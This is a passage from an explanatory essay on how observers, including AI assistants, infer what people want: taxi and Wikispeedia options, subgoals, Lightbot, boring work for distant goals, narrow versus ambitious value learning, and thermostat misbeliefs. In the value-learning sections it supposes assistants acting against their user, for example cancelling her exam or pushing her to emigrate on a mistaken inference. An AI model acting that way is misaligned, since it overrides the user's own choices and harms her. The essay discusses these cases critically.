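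But the observer can get the same total without listing every sequence. In this model the driver's next choice depends only on where she is, so he can combine all the sequences that reach a square before moving on. For each square he needs one running total, which is the probability that she follows the path that far and has just finished an option there. In the example, the totals are 0.2, 0.04, 0.504 and 0.252. If an option could lead from any square to any later one, a path of 20 moves would have 524,288 sequences, but he would need to consider only 210 pairs of squares.

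This shortcut doesn't help with the bigger problem that the observer may not know what options she has. On a grid of 25 squares with four possible moves from each, there are $4^{25}$ fixed policies, or about $10^{15}$, and any collection of them could be her set of options. He has to work out her values again for each collection he considers.

### Taxi drivers on a grid

Cundy and Filan tested the method on a standard problem in which a taxi driver on a five-by-five grid picks up a passenger at one of four landmarks and delivers them to another. A move costs 1, a failed attempt to pick up or put down the passenger costs 10, and a delivery earns 20. In their version, up to five squares are free to enter, perhaps because they have little traffic or the driver enjoys them. The observer has to infer which ones. There are 68,406 possible answers. (Cundy and Filan's figure of 6.7 million counts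 the same squares again in every order.)

The simulated driver had two options, each leading to a square near a landmark. An observer whose model included these options continued to assign high probability to the true reward function as it saw more trips. An observer using the flat model assigned that function less and less probability, because it had to explain every familiar detour as a preference for certain squares.

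In a second test, the observer knew only that the driver had up to three options, each leading to one of 16 squares near the landmarks, which left about 700 possible sets of options. After five trips, the observer gave the true reward function a probability of 0.55, compared with less than 0.03 under the flat model.

So the observer doesn't need to know the driver's exact options, as long as his list of candidates includes them. But this was a small test under favourable conditions. The driver's real options were on the list, she chose exactly as the model assumes, and the reported figures are for an observer who uses the correct $\beta$.

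### Wikispeedia

For a test on real people, Cundy and Filan used records of Wikispeedia, a game in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking as few links as possible. The observer sees the first few clicks and has to pick between the real target and a random article the same number of clicks away, so random guessing would be right half the time.

The modelled player gets a reward of −1 for each click and 20 for reaching the target. She has options for getting to the articles that players visited most often in the training games, such as those on the United States, Europe and Earth. She follows an option with $\beta = 3$ but chooses other links with $\beta = 0.4$. If one of two links is better by 1, she picks it 95% of the time within an option and 60% of the time otherwise.

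Adding options raised the average accuracy from 62% to 66%. The model fit the training games best with about 150 options, and Cundy and Filan find it plausible that a typical player knows one or two hundred topics well enough to navigate to them expertly. The model did about as well as an earlier method that compares the wording of articles, but worse than the best earlier method, which used hand-designed features of the articles and links.

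The improvement is modest, and it isn't clear how much of it comes from modelling how players plan. The list of options gave the model information about which articles players often pass through, which the flat model didn't have. Many players may go through the article on the United States because it has a lot of links, without having planned to go there first. The test also can't show whether options improve inferences about preferences in general, because every player had the same goal of reaching the target.

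Cundy and Filan left out games in which players clicked the "back" button, because the model has no memory of earlier pages. These games could be the most informative about how people plan, since going back often means a player has given up on a plan.

### Where the list of options comes from

Cundy and Filan had to supply plausible options in both tests, as other researchers often do. In *SPLASH!* (2025), demonstrators choose from a list of ready-made behaviours, so the observer knows which option they are following. This can work for someone operating a machine, but taxi drivers don't report which option they are following.

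*A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Ip and colleagues, 2026) gives the observer a library of ways to break tasks into parts. Making soup, for instance, might consist of picking up an onion, chopping it and cooking it. A cook chooses among these breakdowns by a Boltzmann rule, which can favour those with fewer parts. With $\beta = 1$, she is then 7.4 times as likely to choose a breakdown with three parts as one with five. The observer adds up the probabilities of the breakdowns and orderings that could explain her actions. If she picks up a plate that no soup recipe calls for, the observer can treat the plate as irrelevant and keep soup as a possibility, whereas an earlier method would have ruled soup out. But the observer can't recognise a way of making soup that is missing from the library.

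Some methods learn the larger steps from behaviour. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) presents one that divides unlabelled behaviour into a series of intentions and infers a separate map of rewards for each. The observer doesn't have to list the intentions himself. But the method attaches a reward to every intermediate aim, so he still has to work out which aims the person wants for their own sake.

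Another approach is to find out how people divide up tasks and use the results to decide which options are likely.

### Subgoals that save thought

Correa, Ho and colleagues, in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (2023), propose that people choose subgoals that make planning easier. In their example, which resembles the taxi driver's, a woman leaving work needs to get to the post office but has rarely gone there directly. She knows a café on the way, so she plans a route to the café and then a route from there.

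Planning a trip in two parts, with a subgoal in between, can greatly reduce search. Suppose every junction offers three ways on and the post office is ten junctions away. Someone who tries every route has up to $3^{10}$, or 59,049, to consider. If she splits the trip at a café halfway along, each half has up to $3^5$, or 243, routes, which makes 486 in all. Going by the café may be worthwhile even if it adds a few minutes to her walk, because the route takes less thought to plan.

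Correa and colleagues measure how good a set of subgoals $Z$ is by averaging over all the trips a person might need to make:

$$V(Z) = \sum_{s,g} p(s,g)\, V_Z(s,g)$$

Here $p(s,g)$ is how often she has to get from $s$ to $g$. The value of a trip, $V_Z(s,g)$, is the negative of the sum of its length and the time she spends planning it, when she uses whichever subgoals in $Z$ help most. The best set depends on how she searches. Subgoals can save work if she searches systematically, but they can add work if she wanders at random until she finds her destination, because she might have got there without passing the café.

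To see which subgoals people choose, Correa and colleagues had 806 people find their way around 30 small networks, each with eight locations. The screen showed the locations as icons arranged randomly in a circle, and as participants moved, they could see only the connections from their current location. After 30 longer trips mixed with short ones, they answered questions about further trips, such as which location they would visit along the way or set as a subgoal. They also chose one location they would like to be able to teleport to.

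Among the theories that derive subgoals from a general principle, the one based on how much computation a systematic search takes best predicted the answers. A simple rule of thumb predicted them even better: choose the location that lies on the largest number of shortest routes between other places. On a city map, this would often be a bridge. The rule and the theory usually give similar locations, so people may use the rule as an easy substitute for the full calculation.

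This lets an observer list likely options from a map before seeing anyone use it. It also gives some support to Cundy and Filan's choice of the most visited Wikipedia articles, since places on many shortest routes tend to get many visits. But when Correa and colleagues used the short trips to send people to less popular locations, the number of visits predicted people's subgoals less well than the rule about shortest routes did.

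There is less evidence that these subgoals guided people's movements. Correa and colleagues looked at trips where a participant took one of several equally short routes and later named a subgoal for that trip. The route passed through the named subgoal 75.4% of the time, compared with 70.5% expected from choosing randomly among the shortest routes. The difference may be small partly because participants named their subgoals minutes after the trips, when they knew the network better. The instructions also suggested that setting subgoals might help, so the study can't show how often people would set them unprompted.

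### Programs with reusable parts

Researchers can observe people's subgoals by asking about them or by having people write their plans down in full. Correa, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the hierarchical structure of human plans via program generation*, used the second method with Lightbot, a game in which players write a program that makes a robot switch on all the lights in a small world of blocks. The robot can walk, jump, turn left, turn right and switch on a light. The experimenter can also see players' options, because players write them as up to four subroutines, which are sequences of instructions that they can reuse with a single instruction.

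The 171 people in the main analysis had little or no programming experience. They each worked on ten puzzles and earned more for shorter programs. An earlier Lightbot study, *Representational efficiency outweighs action efficiency in human program induction* (2018), had found that people prefer programs that are short or that they could shorten with subroutines. Correa and colleagues found that people reuse subroutines more than this preference would predict.

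In one puzzle, 59 people wrote a 13-instruction program that used one subroutine (walk, walk, walk, switch on the light) three times. Only one person wrote a program of the same length that used a subroutine twice, even though it got the robot to the last light in 15 steps instead of 18. In another puzzle, 19 people wrote a 16-instruction program that kept reusing one short subroutine. Only three wrote a 15-instruction program that made the robot do exactly the same thing, although the shorter program would have paid more.

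Correa and colleagues explain this with a model in which each use of a subroutine makes further uses more likely. After $n$ uses of subroutines in all, $n_k$ of them of subroutine $k$, the next one is

$$\text{subroutine } k \text{ with probability } \frac{n_k}{n+\alpha}, \qquad \text{a new one with probability } \frac{\alpha}{n+\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, someone who has used a single subroutine three times will use it again with probability 3/4 and write a new one with probability 1/4. The model fitted people's programs much better than models based only on length:

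| What people are assumed to prefer | Misfit (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 43,419 |
| Short programs | 33,582 |
| Few robot steps | 31,769 |
| Short programs and few steps | 30,549 |
| Reuse | 26,987 |
| Reuse and few steps | 25,680 |

The measure of misfit penalises models with more adjustable settings. Before fitting the models, Correa and colleagues rewrote just over half the programs in a standard form, partly by using a subroutine wherever possible, which increases reuse. They report similar results without the rewriting.

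A more serious doubt is whether people plan this way outside the game. Players saw four empty subroutines on the screen, which may have encouraged them to look for ways to fill them. They also never carried out the actions themselves. Correa and colleagues call for tests in more natural settings.

If people generally prefer to reuse routines, an observer could use that preference to choose between possible sets of options, favouring a set with a few routines that the person uses repeatedly over one with a special routine for each occasion. The observer would also be less likely to misread inefficient behaviour. Someone who saw only the robot's movements in the first puzzle might conclude that 59 people liked taking three extra steps, when the longer route simply let them reuse a subroutine.

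### Subgoals that belong to the task

In all these accounts, a person adopts subgoals to make planning easier, but sometimes the task requires an intermediate stop. *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* (Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum, 2015) studies how people recognise such stops. In its model, the person gets her reward at the destination only if she has reached every subgoal on the way, in the right order. Between subgoals, she plans by the Boltzmann rule.

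In their experiment, warehouse workers collect items and deliver them to one of three destinations. Each job has one or more lists of required items. On each delivery, a worker follows one list and picks up any other items that don't lengthen the route. Participants saw eight deliveries for a job and had to work out how many lists the job had and what was on them.

A detour to an item is strong evidence that the item is on a worker's list, because she would go out of her way only for something she needs. In the model, each move reduces the worker's reward by 2 and $\beta$ is 6, so a worker with no reason to make a two-move detour is about 26 billion times more likely to go straight on. Passing the same item repeatedly can also be evidence when every route is efficient. If a worker would pass an item by chance on a third of her trips, the probability that she would pass it on all of eight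 trips is 1 in 6,561.

The model favours reusing lists over adding a new one for every delivery. It uses the same reuse rule as the Lightbot model, with $\alpha = 0.015$, so after one delivery, the chance that the next follows a new list is about 1.5%. The model's inferences correlated at 0.973 with those of 29 participants across 22 jobs. A version that considered each delivery separately correlated at only 0.644, because it inferred more lists than were needed to explain the routes.

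Nakahashi and colleagues then simulated a helper who watches a worker set out, guesses what is on her list, and fetches one of the items. After seeing only a few earlier deliveries, a helper using the full model did almost as well as one who knew the lists.

The correlation shows that people can find hidden subgoals when they know some exist, but not how they would interpret a detour when they don't know whether the task requires it. Participants had learned the rules of the warehouse in advance, and those rules exclude a worker who takes a longer route because it is the only one she knows.

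This is a serious omission in the taxi driver's case. If she drives past her workplace, an observer using Nakahashi and colleagues' model would conclude that she had something to do there, such as collecting a parcel. An observer using Cundy and Filan's would consider that she might take that road because it is the one she knows. Both explanations fit her route, but directing her down the shorter road would help her only if the second is right, and would make her miss the parcel if she has one to collect. An observer could find out by showing her the shorter road and seeing whether she takes it.

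Cundy and Filan prefer to keep the task separate from the planner, partly because a general reward function can describe more kinds of task than a list of stops. Such a function can include a reward for stopping at work, so an observer who combined it with options could consider both explanations.

### Learning a task from a few demonstrations

A list of stops is also too limited for many household tasks. Someone who puts a spatula and then a brush into a pot, both upright, may be following the rule "put the utensils in the pot upright, in order of size". To carry out that rule in another kitchen, a robot needs information about which objects count as utensils, what order to put them in and how to hold them.

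*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) presents a method for inferring such rules from one to three demonstrations. The method represents each possible rule as a short Python program that takes the objects in a scene and produces goals, ordered subgoals and constraints for a robot's planner. A model trained on images and text proposes several programs. The planner scores each one by how sensible the demonstration would have been if the program described the person's intention, and the model uses the scores to propose better programs.

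The score comes from a human model with two Boltzmann choices. The person first chooses a plan, such as which objects to move and in what order, and then a way of carrying it out. Zandonati and colleagues assume she prefers plans that can succeed in many ways. To rate a plan, they average $e^{-\beta c}$ over many attempts at carrying it out, where $c$ is the attempt's cost and failed attempts count as zero. They then convert the average back into a cost by taking its negative logarithm and dividing by $\beta$. Suppose that with $\beta = 1$, one plan always works at a cost of 4, while another works only once in a hundred attempts, at a cost of 2. The first is rated 4 and the second 6.6, so the person is more likely to choose the first, even though the second has a lower cost when it works.

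The planner also looks for plans the person could have used but didn't. A detour is evidence of a subgoal only if the person had a more direct plan available. Similarly, keeping a mug upright while moving it to a coaster is evidence of a constraint only if most other good ways of moving the mug would have tilted it.

Zandonati and colleagues first tested the method on 35 tasks in a simulated two-dimensional world, where a robot slides objects around a table. They compared it with a version in which the image-and-text model had to improve its programs without the planner's scores. The table gives the success rates in new scenes:

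| Tasks and demonstrations | With scoring | Without scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial tasks, one demonstration | 30% | 19% |
| Spatial tasks, three demonstrations | 59% | 22% |
| Tasks with conditions or counting, three demonstrations | 24% | 14% |

They then used a real robot arm, which a person steered through long sorting and tidying tasks. The method found the right program for three of the four tasks after one demonstration. When the programs ran on reconstructions of new scenes, the resulting plans succeeded 42% of the time after one demonstration and 57% after three. Without the scoring, the success rate after three demonstrations was 10%. Four tasks are too few to show how often the method would work in general. But removing the scoring greatly reduced performance in both sets of tests, which is good evidence that asking whether a demonstration makes sense for a given intention helps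 identify that intention.

Whether a plan counts as sensible still depends on the robot's planner, which can find alternatives that the person may never have thought of. The rating accounts for how easy a plan is to carry out, but not how easy it is to think of. If the method were applied to the taxi driver, the planner would find the direct road and treat her drive past the workplace as evidence of a subgoal there. To avoid this, it would need information about which roads are familiar to her.

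An observer who only wants to predict the driver's actions doesn't need to work out what she wants. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, also infer programs from behaviour, but theirs describe the person's routine, with no goals or rewards. Someone crossing a road, for example, might be following the program "wait for the green light, then go". The method uses a language model to write many such programs, then uses Bayes' theorem to give more weight to those that are short and match the person's actions. In a simple block-moving game, it predicted people's actions about as well as other people could.

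For the taxi driver, the program might be "drive to work, then turn west". We could use it to predict her route without assuming that she likes the road or has an errand at the office, but it would give no basis for a navigation app to suggest a shorter route.

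## People who do boring work for a distant goal

A model can predict someone's behaviour well even if its account of what she wants is completely wrong. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100.

Suppose a student finds accountancy boring but is studying for an exam in it. One model says that she enjoys studying for its own sake, and so predicts that she will study every day. This is correct on 99 days out of 100. A second model includes the exam as her goal but wrongly predicts that she will take two public holidays off, so it is correct on only 98 days. An observer who picks the model with more correct predictions will conclude that she likes studying.

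The enjoyment model has the wrong reward function, but it makes only one wrong prediction, on the day the goal arrives. The more distant the goal, the more accurate the model is. If the exam came on day 10, the enjoyment model would be right 90% of the time, and the goal model could be more accurate even with several small mistakes in a hundred days. If the exam came on day 1,000, the enjoyment model would be right 99.9% of the time, and two mistakes about holidays would make the goal model less accurate, even though it is the true explanation.

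Bayes' theorem doesn't remove the problem. Suppose each model gives a 99% chance to the action it predicts, and the observer starts out thinking the two models equally likely. Each wrong prediction then counts against a model by a factor of 99. The goal model has made one more wrong prediction than the pleasure model, so the observer ends up believing, at odds of 99 to 1, that she studies for pleasure. If the goal model had given her only an 80% chance of resting on each holiday, the odds would be 4 to 1 in favour of the goal, even though it would still have got both days wrong.

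### Whether closer observation reveals the goal

Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that real observers see how someone studies as well as whether she does. Someone preparing for an exam skips chapters that aren't on the syllabus and returns to the questions she got wrong, whereas someone reading for pleasure has less reason to do either. If the goal model gives each such choice a 90% chance and the enjoyment model gives it 50%, observing eight of them is enough to overturn odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the enjoyment model.

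They call this a reasonable objection but answer it with an example from the history of language modelling. N-gram models, which look only at the few words before the next one, predicted it better than programs built to treat sentences as trees, with phrases nested inside phrases. Researchers had expected the opposite because linguistic theory describes sentences as trees. But the trees mattered mainly in uncommon sentences with long or nested connections, so getting them right added little to the average score. An enjoyment model could likewise learn the habit "skips chapters that aren't on the syllabus" without including the exam, and the goal model would lose its advantage.

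One precedent can't show that the same thing will happen with plans. The comparison also understates the danger. A program that predicts text well is useful even if its designers left out the grammar, because people want its predictions. An assistant needs the reward function to decide how to help, and a model that leaves out the exam can predict nearly every day correctly and still be useless for that purpose.

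### Shortcuts and cigarettes

The wrong reward function eventually leads to wrong predictions, and an observer can learn more from one such error than from months of behaviour that both models predict. Suppose the accountancy institute announces that it will accept the student's old degree in place of the exam. The enjoyment model predicts that she will carry on studying, but she stops. If each model again gives its prediction a probability of 99%, this choice brings the odds back to even, and a second like it would make them 99 to 1 in favour of the goal model.

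Such days may be rare, so Steinhardt and Evans suggest concentrating on the predictions most closely tied to the reward function, such as what happens on day 100. But choosing those predictions requires some idea of what the person wants, so the suggestion is most practical when the observer already has a short list of possible goals.

In other cases, no change of circumstances would expose the mistake. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if there were a treatment that worked for everyone. Perhaps he is in denial about the health effects, or believes he would start again regardless. A model in which he values smoking would correctly predict his behaviour in a wide range of situations, including ones nobody has tried. Yet an assistant that offered him cigarettes at odd moments would not be helping him. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that standard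 IRL could miss a person's true values even with unlimited data from random hypothetical situations.

People use what they know about addiction to judge cases like Bob's. Steinhardt and Evans also mention the idea that choices are better evidence of a person's values when made with more care, for instance after taking expert advice or trying each option for a while. But behaviour alone can't confirm this assumption, and they regard turning it into a workable and safe algorithm as an open problem.

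### Brief snapshots and long records

A hundred-day plan is easiest to recognise by following one person for a hundred days, but internet companies more often have short records of many different people. Econometricians call the first kind of record *panel data* and the second *repeated cross-sections*, and have long known that they can learn little from cross-sections about how individuals change.

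Steinhardt and Evans illustrate this with election polls that question different people each time. If a candidate gains two percentage points after a speech, 2% of voters may have switched to her, or 6% may have switched to her while 4% left.

The same problem can hide a plan completely. Suppose 100 students follow the hundred-day plan, each starting on a different day, and the observer watches them for one day. He finds 99 studying and one taking an exam. He would see the same thing if 99 loved studying and the other loved exams. Watching each student for two days in a row would help only slightly, because just one of the 99 would go from studying to the exam.

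Some companies do have years of data about the same person, but only about what she does online. Their records might show her reading course notes and Wikipedia on most evenings but leave out the exam she passed and the internship it got her, which explain why she was reading. More data of the same kind would make the observer more confident that she reads Wikipedia because she enjoys it.

Rohin Shah, who republished the essay in a series on value learning, notes that short records would not be a problem for an observer who knew someone's entire policy. The policy would include what she would do if a shortcut appeared. Knowing Bob's entire policy would not settle his case, though, since his policy is to smoke either way.

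### Narrow and ambitious value learning

So far, the observer has mistaken a means for an end. Whether this matters depends on what the observer is supposed to learn. In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes two extremes.

*Narrow value learning* aims to learn the subgoals and instrumental wants a person is acting on now. A narrow assistant learns that its user wants an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or wants to fix a bug without creating new ones. It might correct what she would recognise as a mistake, but it doesn't replace her plans with very different ones.

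*Ambitious value learning* aims at what she wants in the very long run, including what she would want on full reflection. If she died tomorrow, an ambitious system could keep pursuing her goals. It might also choose quite different subgoals for the coming months or years, if they would better achieve what she really wants.

The ambitious aim is attractive in theory because a system that achieved it could identify which plans are worth following. Christiano thinks achieving it is very hard. People are unsure, and often inconsistent, about questions such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's, and he doubts that there is always a single answer to what a person wants. The system would also have to extend a person's values to questions they have never faced, such as which kinds of creatures matter or how to use unforeseen technologies. Christiano sees no clear way to do this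 even with unlimited computing power.

Narrow learning looks much more achievable, and it meets needs that people already have. Its main weakness is that the user loses most of the benefit of a capable machine's long-term plans, which could be far better than her own. The machine would only help with her existing plans and correct obvious errors.

Christiano argues that narrow learning can go further than it seems, partly because some instrumental goals are very general. People want to stay in control of their AI systems, gain resources, and better understand the world and their own wishes. A machine could pursue these goals as capably as it can and leave the final goals to its users. A narrow learner could also help someone deliberate by catching errors she would want caught, and the result could then define what she values. People who have good help with each short-term step may also be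 able to carry out sophisticated plans of their own.

These arguments make narrow learning a sensible place to start, but it is still difficult. The machine would need a robust concept of "meaningful control", for example, which people rarely have to spell out. Even a modest assistant has to distinguish means from ends to some degree, because a summary that saves the student a week of reading helps her if she is reading to pass the exam, but not if she enjoys the reading.

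### When a subgoal outlives its purpose

The difference between the two aims matters when circumstances change. Suppose the student needs the exam for a job at a particular firm. Each day of study has a utility of −1 for her and the job has a utility of 150, so the whole 99-day plan is worth 51. On day 60, the firm drops the requirement and offers her the job. Studying for the remaining 39 days would now have a total utility of −39, since she gets the job either way.

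An assistant that had learned only the subgoal would keep blocking out her evenings and declining invitations, and would be doing well by the standard it had learned. Inferring options, as in the taxi driver's case, wouldn't prevent this, because a list of her routines doesn't show what each routine is for. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a related problem with chatbots. Developers train them on judgements collected at one time, and the chatbots keep relying on those judgements while their users and the world change.

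The assistant could avoid the mistake without learning her ultimate values. It would also need to learn that she is studying for the sake of the job, and to check from time to time whether that is still true. When the firm changed its rules, the assistant could tell her and let her decide. This fits Christiano's idea of narrow learning, since she would readily agree that continuing was an error.

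An ambitious assistant would stop sooner, but it could stop too soon. It might infer from her messages that she would be happier as a gardener, and cancel the exam on day 10 while the firm still required it. If the inference was wrong, she would lose the job. A narrow assistant's errors tend to keep her following a plan she chose herself, and she can usually notice and correct them.

People also cling to subgoals without help from an assistant. In the experiment reported in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* (the vmPFC is a region at the front of the brain), players filled a net with one kind of seafood over many rounds and received their reward only when it was full. They stayed with their current goal more than an optimal planner would. So if the student goes on studying after day 60, an observer can't easily tell whether she has come to enjoy it or is simply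 finishing what she started.

Researchers can't safely use language models in place of people to study this. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) used the same kind of task and found that most of the models tested differed from people in how firmly they kept to a goal. GPT-5, for instance, persisted more than people did.

### Keeping to a restaurant that is now farther away

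Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, tested whether people stick to a goal even when they have no reason to prefer it. They asked 50 students to steer a hungry figure across a grid to either of two equally distant restaurants in as few steps as possible. They warned the students that random drift would sometimes push the figure off course.

In the tenth and last round, the drift was planned rather than random. As soon as the figure moved towards one restaurant and away from the other, the program pushed it one square in the opposite direction. The restaurant the student had chosen was now two steps farther away than the other. Of the 50 students, 35 still went to it. A simulated planner that maximised reward, with some Boltzmann noise, never did so in 50 attempts.

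An observer using the Boltzmann choice rule would interpret this as a preference for the original restaurant. If he treats the decision as a single choice, with $\beta = 1$ and each step reducing utility by 1, he will conclude that the students valued that restaurant more than the other, by the equivalent of about 2.8 steps. But the experimenters had made the restaurants equally desirable, and the students had to pick one somehow.

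Two steps is a small loss, and some students may not have noticed that the other restaurant was now closer. Inattention is a less convincing explanation for the next experiment, in which 20 people came to a crossroads on the way. The two paths were equally long, but one led to only one restaurant and the other could still lead to either. People who had taken four steps before the crossroads chose the path to a single restaurant about 86% of the time.

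In an online repeat, the figure was 64%. People who reached the crossroads at the start took the closed path only 34% of the time, perhaps to keep their options open until they had decided. When Cheng and colleagues moved the restaurants so that both paths led to both restaurants, neither preference appeared, so the layout of the barriers wasn't the cause.

This makes temptation harder to detect. The walker's detour around the doughnut shop was evidence that doughnuts tempted her. The people at the crossroads also gave up an option, but they would have lost nothing by ending up at the other restaurant, which was just as good.

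A third experiment suggests that people commit to their next goal before they reach the current one. Twenty players collected dots from a screen that showed two at a time, with a new dot appearing whenever a player reached one. If the new dot and the remaining old one were equally far away, players tended to go for the old one, which they had probably already picked as their next target.

In *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) repeated the restaurant game under different social conditions. In the rigged round, 56% of the people who played alone kept to their original restaurant. The share was 88% when people played alongside a computer program they believed to be a person, and 92% when they played alongside a real person. The instructions said that the players' choices didn't affect one another.

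Some of the increase may come from politeness, since people chose a different restaurant from the one the program chose in 70% of rounds. But persistence also rose when the other person just sat in the room reading a book. A fixed preference for one restaurant can't explain why people kept to it more often when someone else was there. They may care about appearing consistent, or find it easier to stick to a decision with someone present.

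Commitment makes it easier to infer where someone is going, which is what narrow learning requires. Cheng and colleagues gave the routes from the crossroads experiments to a Bayesian observer, which identified people's destinations sooner than the simulated planner's. But commitment can mislead an observer who is trying to infer how much someone values reaching her destination.

### Whether one score can rank whole futures

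Suppose the drift pushes a student who was heading for the left restaurant one square to the right. Another student, heading for the right restaurant, could reach the same square without drift. If their rewards depend only on where they are and what they do next, they should behave alike. The observer has to take the past into account to explain why most students pushed off course like the first one turn back to the left.

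*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) includes this limitation in a broader case against using reward functions to represent human values. The usual sum of rewards reflects the past only if each state records it.

Suppose someone stays at home on Friday while a friend moves house. Whether she has done something wrong depends on whether she promised on Monday to help. If the state describes only Friday, the sum of rewards is the same whether or not she promised. The observer can add the promise to the state, but he must already know which parts of the past matter to her.

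He could instead give each complete future a single score, in line with Russell's definition of preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that such a score can take account of promises, but they object that scores of this kind can fit any behaviour. Someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges may like apples more, or she may assign a value of 1 to that exact sequence and 0 to every other. An observer can't use her behaviour to rule out the second explanation without restricting the possible scores in advance. Many such scores would also take far too much computation to maximise, which makes them unlikely descriptions of what people want.

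Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' deeper objection is that any single score ranks every pair of futures. They describe someone choosing between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither, yet not consider them equally good. If she did consider them exactly equal, an extra $100 for moving would make her prefer to move. If she is still torn after that offer, no pair of scores can represent her view.

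A range of values can represent a person's lack of preference between two options, even when one improves slightly. Suppose a woman values staying in her country at between 4 and 9 and emigrating at between 5 and 8. Raising the second range by 0.1 leaves the two overlapping, so she still has no preference. An observer who insists on a single number for each option would interpret her hesitation as meaning that the options are equally good, and an assistant relying on that interpretation might push her to emigrate for a trivial gain.

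Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that preferences come from people's values and reasons, and change as people learn and reflect. If the student gives up accountancy because she has learned what the work is like, an assistant can reasonably follow her better-informed wishes. If her values have changed instead, neither her old wishes nor her new ones are better informed, and a record of her choices can't determine which should count. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that aligning a system with someone's preferences at one moment may misrepresent her longer-term commitments.

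The practice that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise is common. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers, found that most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences as a substitute. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose assistant instead follow the standards of a good assistant. It would still learn what its user wants, but would leave hard choices to her and help her make them with good information.

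*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) contains the best reply to this proposal. Preference data will probably remain important because behavioural data are so abundant, and the standards of a role can conflict just as a person's values can. For example, a good assistant should be both candid and kind, and there may be no common scale for deciding how much of one to give up for the other. Hard choices would therefore still arise if standards replaced preferences.

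The reply does not show that a single score can represent someone who has no preference, and *AI Agents and Hard Choices* agrees that preference data can't reveal a person's values in such cases. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do consider reward functions suitable for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value against another, such as buying groceries or planning a trip. Planning a hundred days of study is probably such a task once the student has decided to take the exam, but deciding whether to become an accountant may not be.

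## People who misjudge the controls or cannot take the best action

Observers can misjudge even a simple goal if they are wrong about what the person believed, could do or noticed. Suppose a woman comes home to a house at 16°C. She wants it at 21, but turns the thermostat up to 30 because she thinks a higher setting heats the house faster. An observer who assumes she knows how thermostats work will conclude that she wants the house at 30.

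The restaurant model in an earlier section allowed for false beliefs about which shops were open. This woman's false belief is about what her own action does. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed a method for inferring beliefs of this kind. They assume that a person plans well for the world as she believes it to be, so the value of an action is

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \hat T(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

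Here $\hat T(s' \mid s,a)$ is how likely she *thinks* action $a$ is to lead from state $s$ to state $s'$. She then chooses an action by the Boltzmann rule.

If the observer knows neither a person's beliefs nor her rewards, many combinations of the two will fit her behaviour. Reddy and colleagues therefore begin with tasks whose rewards the observer knows, and look for the beliefs that make her actions most likely. The observer can then use these beliefs to work out what she wants in other tasks.

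One known task is rarely enough to show what someone believes about the controls. Suppose the observer asks the woman to heat the house to 20 and she sets the dial to 30. She may think that the dial reads ten degrees too high, that it controls the speed of heating, or that every setting leads to 20. If the observer then asks for 18, she will choose 28 if she thinks the dial reads too high, but 30 again if she thinks it controls the speed.

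### Scrambled buttons and a lunar lander

Reddy and colleagues first tested the method on simulated users. On a grid of 49 squares, each user had four buttons that didn't do what she expected, so pressing "left" might move her down. The method inferred her beliefs accurately when the buttons were scrambled the same way everywhere, but less accurately when the scrambling varied from square to square. Another simulated user kept overshooting a target because she steered a moving point as if it had no inertia, and the method correctly inferred this mistake.

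The third simulation tested whether knowing a user's beliefs about the controls helps an observer infer her preferences. Standard IRL failed to learn the rewards of a user with scrambled buttons because it assumed she was trying to reach the places where she ended up. It learned them accurately when given the beliefs inferred from the known tasks. A method that tried to learn beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than IRL with the inferred beliefs, which suggests that the known tasks are essential.

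Reddy and colleagues tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires three engines to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each played 45 rounds without help and 45 with an assistant. The assistant used the inferred beliefs to guess where the player expected the craft to go next, then chose the action that would come closest to taking it there.

With help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often ($p < 0.0001$ for both). They also rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

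| Statement | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |

The players acted as though the game ran more slowly than it did. Reddy and colleagues take this as evidence of a false belief about the physics, but slow reactions could also explain it. Players managed only 18 actions a minute without help, compared with 84 with help. Reddy and colleagues also acknowledge that someone may understand how a system works and still plan with a simpler version of it because the real one is too hard to think through.

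The assistant reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which might have helped players whatever they believed. The study didn't include an assistant that only slowed the craft down, so the assistant's success doesn't show that the inferred beliefs were correct. According to the appendix to *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, the beliefs inferred from each participant's own play matched those inferred from earlier participants. The players may have shared a misconception, or the game may have been too fast for all of them. The study provides good evidence that the method can help people control a machine, but the evidence that it improves inferences about what they want comes only from simulations.

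### Actions that aren't available

An observer can also be wrong about which actions a person can take. Steinhardt and Evans point out that if he thinks she could have done something that was impossible for her, he may infer that she places a high value on not doing it.

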